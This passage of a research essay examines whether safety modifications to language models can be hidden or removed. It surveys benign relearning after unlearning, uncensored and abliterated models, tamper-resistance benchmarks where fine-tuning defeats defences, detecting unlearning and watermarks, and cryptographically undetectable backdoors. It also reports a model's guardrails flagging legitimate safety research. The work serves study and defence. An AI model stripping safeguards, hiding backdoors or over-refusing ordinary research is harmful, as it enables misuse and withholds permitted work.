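Knowing when to stop training would also help the attacker. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed earlier recovery experiments and found that recovery rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily. They scored each run at its best point, which a real attacker could identify only by testing the model on the forgotten subject.

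An attacker who seems to have removed a modification still has to tell recovered knowledge from plausible errors. Łucki and colleagues found that adding optimised text could make an RMU model conversational again on hazardous questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. People who need a model's help with a dangerous subject may not know enough to notice the errors.

For well-known hazards, much of this information is already public. Anyone can use WMDP to check for hazardous biology knowledge, or guess that a chatbot was trained to refuse questions about weapons. Output statistics would help an attacker more if the developer had kept the protected subject secret. They matter most for privacy, where finding the forgotten text is itself the harm, as in the attack *TRACE* describes.

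No published experiment seems to measure directly how much finding a modification helps an attacker remove it. Such an experiment would involve giving two groups of attackers the same model and budget, and telling only one group what the developer had protected. The closest experiments compare training material that is more or less related to the subject the model was made to forget, and their results conflict.

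In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models on text of high, medium or low relevance, none of which contained the answers to the test questions. They then measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the original model's. For a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with NPO, the overlap was 0.08 before this training. It rose to 0.26 with highly relevant text, 0.17 with moderately relevant text and 0.15 with meaningless filler.

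They concluded that more relevant text recovers more, and that even irrelevant text always recovers something. Their results for facts about famous people contradict the second conclusion, because irrelevant text lowered the overlap for all three unlearning methods. With NPO, moderately relevant text also did slightly better than highly relevant text.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because the collections of text differed in size, so some models had more training than others. When they gave every model the same number of training steps and compared each model's best score, relevant text lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, filler did about as well as the other text.

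They then tested what does matter by trying to get a model to name ten invented authors from TOFU that it had forgotten. Training it on other facts about these authors helped less than training it on similarly worded questions about different authors. In one case, training on the other facts recovered no names, while training on the similarly worded questions brought names back after a few updates.

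So knowing the subject of the forgotten text may help an attacker less than knowing its form. But TOFU's questions follow unusually regular templates, and a real safety modification would remove knowledge that comes from far more varied documents.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from training on related text. Such text can share more of the network's internal structure with the suppressed knowledge than unrelated text does, so training on it may restore that knowledge more strongly. But the theory covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, and models learn much of their hazardous knowledge in their original training.

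The other two comparisons also conflict. In the toy networks, training on the forgotten rule was much faster and more reliable than training on other rules. In the Zephyr experiments, about half as much material on the hazardous subject gave scores of 62.4% for RMU, 47.4% for NPO and 57.3% for refusal training. The harmless material gave nearly the same scores for RMU and refusal training, and a higher score for NPO.

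None of these designs isolates how much an attacker gains from knowing which subject the model was trained to forget. Text about that subject may teach the model something new as well as restore what it had lost, so faster recovery would not show the size of that gain. The researchers also already knew the subject when they chose the text, so no attacker in these studies had to infer it from output statistics first.

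### Altered models in circulation

Many people don't need to remove safety modifications themselves, because others have already published models with them removed. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face as of September 2025. They came from 1,303 accounts and had at least 43 million downloads, though one person can download a model many times.

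Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five originals on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 74.1% and 18.8%, which explains why Messenger cites a range of 74% to 80%.

The selection of those 20 models favoured large and recent ones from each family, so they were not a random sample. The count of repositories is also imprecise. Sokhansanj found them by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", but a model built for role-play may have kept its safety training, and many repositories hold compressed copies of other people's models.

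10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) classifies 3,471 of 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies. The rest are merged models and training data sets. Deleting one original therefore does little to make a model unavailable. After somebody released a tool in late 2025 that automates the removal, production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. A search reported in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face under the label "abliterated" alone, compared with about 600 in 2024.

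The modifications that 10a Labs describes target refusals. Abliteration involves finding a direction inside the network, which requires the weights. The attacker doesn't first have to discover a secret list of protected inputs from the model's probabilities.

These counts show that removing refusals is common and that users can benefit from it without technical skill. They don't measure how often people remove unlearning, or whether the people who altered the models studied the safeguards first.

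### Defences tested against informed attackers

Developers of tamper-resistant models reply that they can build safeguards that withstand further training, even by attackers who know about them. Hossain and colleagues tested this claim on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, each adjusted to the model under attack. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a ruined model is of little use to an attacker.

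On every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Among the five defended versions, TAR had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it had already reduced accuracy on the general-knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. CRL, another defended version, reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves. On two of the models, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut general-knowledge accuracy on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

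The defences looked better against a weaker attacker, who had little harmful data and a short training run. Tuning a defence called Booster for this case reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the stronger version of the same attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence the researchers tuned. Such defences may stop accidental damage or a casual attempt, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training.

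Defences tend to do better in tests run by their own designers. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that designers' papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defences withstand several hundred in other researchers' attacks. *TamperBench* did not include TokenBuncher or CTRAP, whose strong results came from their designers' own tests.

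*TamperBench* may understate what a specialist could do, because its attackers adjusted standard attacks to each model but did not invent new ones to exploit a particular defence. The researchers used the original papers' settings for most of the defences, and better tuning might make those defences more effective. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, though shorter trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar or higher harmfulness scores. The grader judged whether answers were specific and convincing, so the scores don't establish that the answers would work.

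The study also covers only defences that teach a model to refuse. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses curating training data as a way to make open-weight models more resistant to tampering. For existing unlearning methods, Yoon and colleagues report that rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made recovery using harmless text less effective and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. They designed this defence against the kind of recovery they had studied, so their result is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who trains on hazardous material.

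Developers could attack their own models before release to find out how much protection remains. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for assessing the worst-case risks of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures contained no evidence that developers were comprehensively testing what their models could do with safeguards removed.

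## Making the change itself hard to detect, and what that costs

Hiding a modification does little to stop attackers who can retrain the model, because they don't need to find the modification first, but developers may have other reasons to hide one. People who ask a company to remove their records from a model gain little if attackers can tell from the removal which records to look for. Developers may also prefer not to reveal exactly which questions a safeguard covers.

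No developer can hide an effective safeguard from an observer who has the original model and asks about the protected subject. Suppose the original gives a usable answer to a protected question with probability $a$, and the modified model does so with a lower probability $b$. The observer gets one reply, equally likely to come from either model, and guesses "original" if the answer is usable. The guess is right with probability

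$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If the safeguard cuts the probability from 90% to 5%, the observer is right 92.5% of the time after a single reply. A more effective safeguard is easier to detect in this comparison. The developer can hope to hide the change only by making the modified model look like a retrained model that never learned the protected material.

### Indistinguishability from a retrained model

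Training involves chance, so unlearning and retraining could each produce many slightly different models. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give the usual formal condition for how closely the two collections should match. If $M$ is the unlearned model and $A$ the retrained one, then for every set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M \in \mathcal{T}] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A \in \mathcal{T}] + \delta \qquad \Pr[A \in \mathcal{T}] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M \in \mathcal{T}] + \delta$$

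When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Larger values allow larger differences.

This condition limits every possible test, whether it uses entropy, perplexity or a statistic not yet devised. A test flags some set of models as unlearned, so its true positive rate can be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus $\delta$. With a false positive rate of 5% and a negligible $\delta$, the true positive rate can't exceed about 14% when $\epsilon$ is 1, 37% when it is 2, or 95% when it is 3.

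The condition is hard to check for a large language model because retraining one is rarely practical. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that evaluations rely on proxy measures instead. Most direct comparisons with a retrained model use small image classifiers.

### How unlearned models still differ

An early comparison used entropy. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) made classifiers forget a whole category of images. One of their methods, Boundary Shrink, finds the nearest wrong category for each forgotten image and trains the classifier to give that label instead. When they plotted the entropy of the predictions on the forgotten images, it was low for the original classifier, which had trained on them, and higher for a classifier retrained without them. Their methods came closer to the retrained classifier's pattern than training on random labels did,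 because random labels raised the entropy so much that the forgotten images stood out again.

Similar entropy wasn't enough to hide the change, though. On CIFAR-10, the retrained classifier never labeled a forgotten image correctly, while Boundary Shrink's classifier labeled 5.94% of them correctly. An observer who showed Boundary Shrink's classifier 100 images from the forgotten category would expect about six correct labels, and even one would be strong evidence that it hadn't been retrained.

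Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, looked at how a retrained classifier labels images from a class left out of its training data. If that class is cars, it usually labels them as trucks. They trained a small detector to recognise trucks from the model's logit for "truck", then counted how many car images the detector classified as trucks. The table gives the results for cars and trucks and for two similar pairs.

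| Model | Digit 8 taken for 3 | Car taken for truck | Beaver taken for shrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Further training on retained data | 58.7% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| SalUn (edits only the most relevant weights) | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| TREW (their own method) | 71.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% |

Methods designed to pass ordinary membership tests did especially badly because they suppressed the forgotten label without reproducing the mistakes a retrained model would make. TREW came much closer, but its gap of 6.5 points for cars was still several times the variation between runs. The test needs at least one retrained model for comparison, so it is practical for a small classifier but not for most people studying a large language model.

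Hsu and colleagues found another difference by adding slight noise to forgotten images. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they compare how often an unlearned model $m$ and a retrained model $a$ recognise noisy copies $x'$:

$$r = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises the copies more often than it should, which is called residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a very small noise level. On a reduced version of the same data, the NTK unlearning method was on average within about three points of the retrained model on four standard measures, but its ratio stayed above 1.

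They also prove a theorem that they say shows such disagreement is inevitable, but the experiments are better evidence. The probability that the theorem guarantees can be tiny, about 0.003% when $\epsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.00001. The theorem also assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

Their remedy, RURK, trains the model not to recognise noisy copies of the forgotten images. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small amounts of noise and pushed it below 1 for larger amounts. Hsu and colleagues consider a low ratio more tolerable than a high one, which makes sense if the aim is to remove information about the images. But a low ratio is no better at concealing the change, because an observer can use a difference in either direction to detect it.

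### Differential privacy

Adding noise during unlearning, as *TRACE* tried, or diluting the training data can weaken a signature, but neither limits what a better test might find. Differential privacy does set a limit, usually by capping each example's influence on a training update and then adding random noise. The resulting guarantee has the same form as the inequalities above, except that it compares models whose training data differ by one example.

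If a model already meets the guarantee with a small $\epsilon$, it is hard to distinguish from one that never saw a given person's record. When that person asks for deletion, the developer can leave the model unchanged, so an attacker has no before-and-after versions to compare.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the amount of protected material grows. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, has an $\epsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The bound for $k$ examples together is roughly $k\epsilon$, or about 14 for seven copies, which rules out almost nothing. It is weaker still for a subject like virology, which fills thousands of documents. Differential privacy is also designed to let a model learn what many documents have in common,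 so it suits deleting one person's data much better than removing a dangerous subject.

Even this limited protection comes with much weaker performance. VaultGemma scored 39.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, against 61.0% for Gemma 3 1B. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2% against 39.8%. Its developers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in other ways too, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. In return, a search using about a million training samples found no text that VaultGemma had memorised.

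Developers can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone, which protects only the fine-tuning data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports the effect on sorting news stories by topic and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task where guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and task | No privacy | $\epsilon = 3$ | $\epsilon = 8$ |
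|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, news topics | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentence pairs | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B, news topics | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma-1B, sentence pairs | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

Most of the loss had already occurred at an $\epsilon$ of 8, where the formal limit on a tester is close to 100%. The guarantee is therefore weak, but it may still help in practice because real tests usually fall well short of that limit.

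Differential privacy also changes the output statistics. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the noise flattens a model's distributions, spreading probability over more possible next tokens, some of which lead to false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training and asked it to write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an $\epsilon$ of 16 and 31.6% with a stricter $\epsilon$ of 8. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so the model apparently learned nothing useful about these topics at the stricter setting.

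Human readers sometimes found a larger difference. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% with an $\epsilon$ of 16, although the readers judged only 30 topics. An observer might notice the flatter distributions and guess that the developer used differential privacy. But the noise isn't aimed at any one person's data, so the flattening shouldn't reveal whose record the developer wants to protect.

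### Plausible alternative answers

Another way to imitate a retrained model is to work out what it would say and train the unlearned model to say that. TREW does this for image classifiers. It removes the forgotten label $f$ from the original model's probabilities, rescales the others to add up to 1, and then favours the labels most similar to the forgotten one:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\tilde{p}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j \ne f}\tilde{p}(j \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_j}}$$

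Here $\tilde{p}$ is the rescaled probability, $s_y$ is the similarity of label $y$ to the forgotten label, and $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts. In an invented example, the original model gives a photograph of a car 90% for "car", 5% for "truck", 3% for "ship" and 2% for "cat". Removing "car" and rescaling gives the other labels 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\beta s_y$ is 2 for truck, 1 for ship and 0 for cat, the target becomes about 78%, 17% and 4%. The model learns to misclassify cars roughly as a model never trained on them would.

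Making every wrong answer equally likely would not hide the change. In *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add a term to gradient ascent that pushes a classifier towards equally low confidence in its wrong answers. They prove a form of privacy for the forgotten labels, under which a prediction should be about as likely whatever the true label was. But a classifier retrained without the forgotten data gives "truck" a much higher probability than other wrong answers for a car, so a flat distribution protects the label while making the image easier to identify as forgotten.

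Language models are harder to imitate because a question can have many wrong answers, each with many wordings. A developer who trains a model to give one invented birthplace for an author it is meant to forget may replace one detectable pattern with another. A model that had never been trained on the author would probably spread its answers over several towns, while the modified one would name the same town with high confidence. To avoid this, the developer would have to match the whole distribution of answers without a retrained model to copy.

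FUMA found that more thorough forgetting made unlearning easier to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan also detected unlearning in "Who's Harry Potter", a published model that learned generic substitutes for details of the novels, by comparing its weights with the original model's.

The bigger problem is that plausible alternatives are false. A doctor whose legitimate question about a pathogen is refused knows to look elsewhere, but might believe a convincing wrong answer, and the better that answer hides the safeguard, the more likely the doctor is to believe it. A vague answer would avoid falsehood, but the doctor still might not realise that the model was withholding something. Inventing facts about a private person could also harm that person more than leaving the original data in place.

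### Filtering the data before training

A developer can train a model that never learns the material instead of making another model imitate one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

The filter first searched each document for terms drawn from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up over 90% of the total. One version removed all the others, or 8.42% of the main training documents. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training, and put back those the model classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

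The filtered models scored at about chance on completing statements about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid the circuit-breaker defence.

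Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. On 1,000 questions about biological threats, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a summary of the paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

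In a statement published by the University of Oxford, Casper said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is stronger than the experiments support, because further training did add some knowledge. In autumn 2026, O'Brien worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the study had painted "a too rosy picture". He now argues that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can train them on the missing material or supply it in the prompt, and that the problem will get worse as models become more capable.

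Developers have started to filter training data for much larger models. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak".

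Filtering the training data leaves the public no before-and-after pair of models to compare, although Moonshot must have had some version without the measures to get the 90.5% figure. Filtering also meets the formal target exactly, since a model trained without the material is by definition the retrained model.

Even so, outsiders may be able to tell what is missing by asking the model suitable questions. They could find, for example, that it answers general science questions well but does no better than chance on hazardous biology. They couldn't be sure that the developer had removed the subject on purpose, but good scores on neighbouring subjects would make an accident less likely. A missing record about one private person doesn't stand out in this way, because models know nothing about most people. Making a model look retrained therefore hides small deletions much better than large ones.

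### Undetectable backdoors and watermarks

Cryptographers have proved that some changes to a model can be undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and hides a backdoor in it. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

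An observer who can only query the classifier would see a difference only by producing a valid signature without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can do this except with negligible probability, even if it can also query the original classifier. A separate construction for some simple kinds of network stays undetectable even when the observer has the weights and training data.

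These results don't apply to safety modifications. The backdoor stays hidden because it acts only on inputs that nobody can find without a secret key, while a safeguard against questions about weapons has to act on questions that ordinary people can type. An observer can try some of these questions without knowing the developer's list. If a fraction $q$ of the observer's questions fall in the protected class, the expected number of hits after $n$ questions is $qn$. This fraction is negligible for the backdoor, but when a safeguard covers a well-known subject, the observer can choose questions that bring it close to 1.

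A safeguard could stay hidden from someone who never guesses its subject, but it would also have no effect on that person's questions. A developer could use a secret trigger to switch a safeguard *off* for approved users. The cryptographic result might then hide the trigger, but the safeguard would remain visible to everyone else.

Text watermarks are a better-tested comparison. They change how a model chooses among possible words so that someone with a secret key can later recognise its output. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a scheme whose output no efficient observer can distinguish from ordinary output without the key, again under a cryptographic assumption. The scheme uses the randomness in word choice, so it needs text with enough entropy and can't mark an answer that has only one sensible wording.

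Many simpler watermarking schemes are detectable. A common type uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then raises the logits of the favoured ones. To detect this type, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), ask a model to make the same choice after different preceding words and check whether its preferences shift as a watermark would make them. Another type reuses a fixed sequence of random numbers, so they check whether repeated requests produce too few different replies. Their tests reliably detected the main types of watermark on open models with a limited number of queries. They found no strong evidence of a watermark in the commercial services they tried, which ran GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

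Making a mark harder to detect can also make it easier to remove. A steady preference for certain words can survive a fair amount of editing, but the tests detect that preference. The 2023 undetectable scheme needs a long enough stretch of unaltered text, so changing words throughout a passage can remove the mark. The trade-off is not absolute, because Christ and Gunn showed in 2024 that a different construction can stay undetectable and tolerate a certain proportion of random edits. Deliberate rewriting is harder to withstand.

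A watermark is much easier to hide than a safeguard because it only affects the choice among words that would all have been acceptable, while a safeguard has to change what the answer tells the user. Researchers could still detect many watermarks, including some designed to preserve the model's overall distribution, so it is unlikely that developers could hide a safeguard by careful tuning alone.

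### Secrecy and auditability

Privacy researchers have the clearest reason to want the change hidden. Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should leak no information about the forgotten data, so for them a visible trace is a failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves a face-recognition payment system. If the system still recognises slightly altered images of that person, an attacker might use one to gain access.

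The argument for keeping misuse safeguards secret is that attackers can't easily avoid or attack something they don't know about. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as one motive for hiding watermarks, but conclude that secrecy may not work because an attacker can also run the researchers' tests.

The opposing view in cryptography goes back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. A safeguard that works only while nobody knows about it fails that standard. Finlayson and colleagues also favour openness, arguing that scores should stay available to customers.

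Auditors can still ask a model dangerous questions and record its answers, even if the developer has hidden the safeguard. It is harder for them to tell whether the model never learned the subject or learned it and had that knowledge suppressed. An evaluator who mistakes suppressed knowledge for ignorance could approve the release of weights that are more dangerous than they look.

A developer could hide a modification from the public and give auditors the original model or the training records, much as the owner of a watermark can share its key. The auditors would then depend on the developer's honesty. They would also need to check that customers get the same model, but Hoque and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can often recognise an auditor's special test inputs.

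When a safety modification is hidden, users don't know that they should look elsewhere. O'Brien reports that the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable have begun to flag some tasks in his safety research, especially work on making training hardware run more efficiently, and mentions being moved to Opus, a less capable model. Because the flags are visible, he can report the problem and make other arrangements. If the model had given worse answers without any notice, he might have blamed his own code or published a mistaken result.

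A developer can disclose its safeguards without publishing every protected question. OpenAI tells customers that classifiers check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Moonshot announced which subject it had filtered and how that affected results on its own test. An attacker could have guessed most of this, but O'Brien needed Moonshot's figures to argue that its filtering had achieved little.
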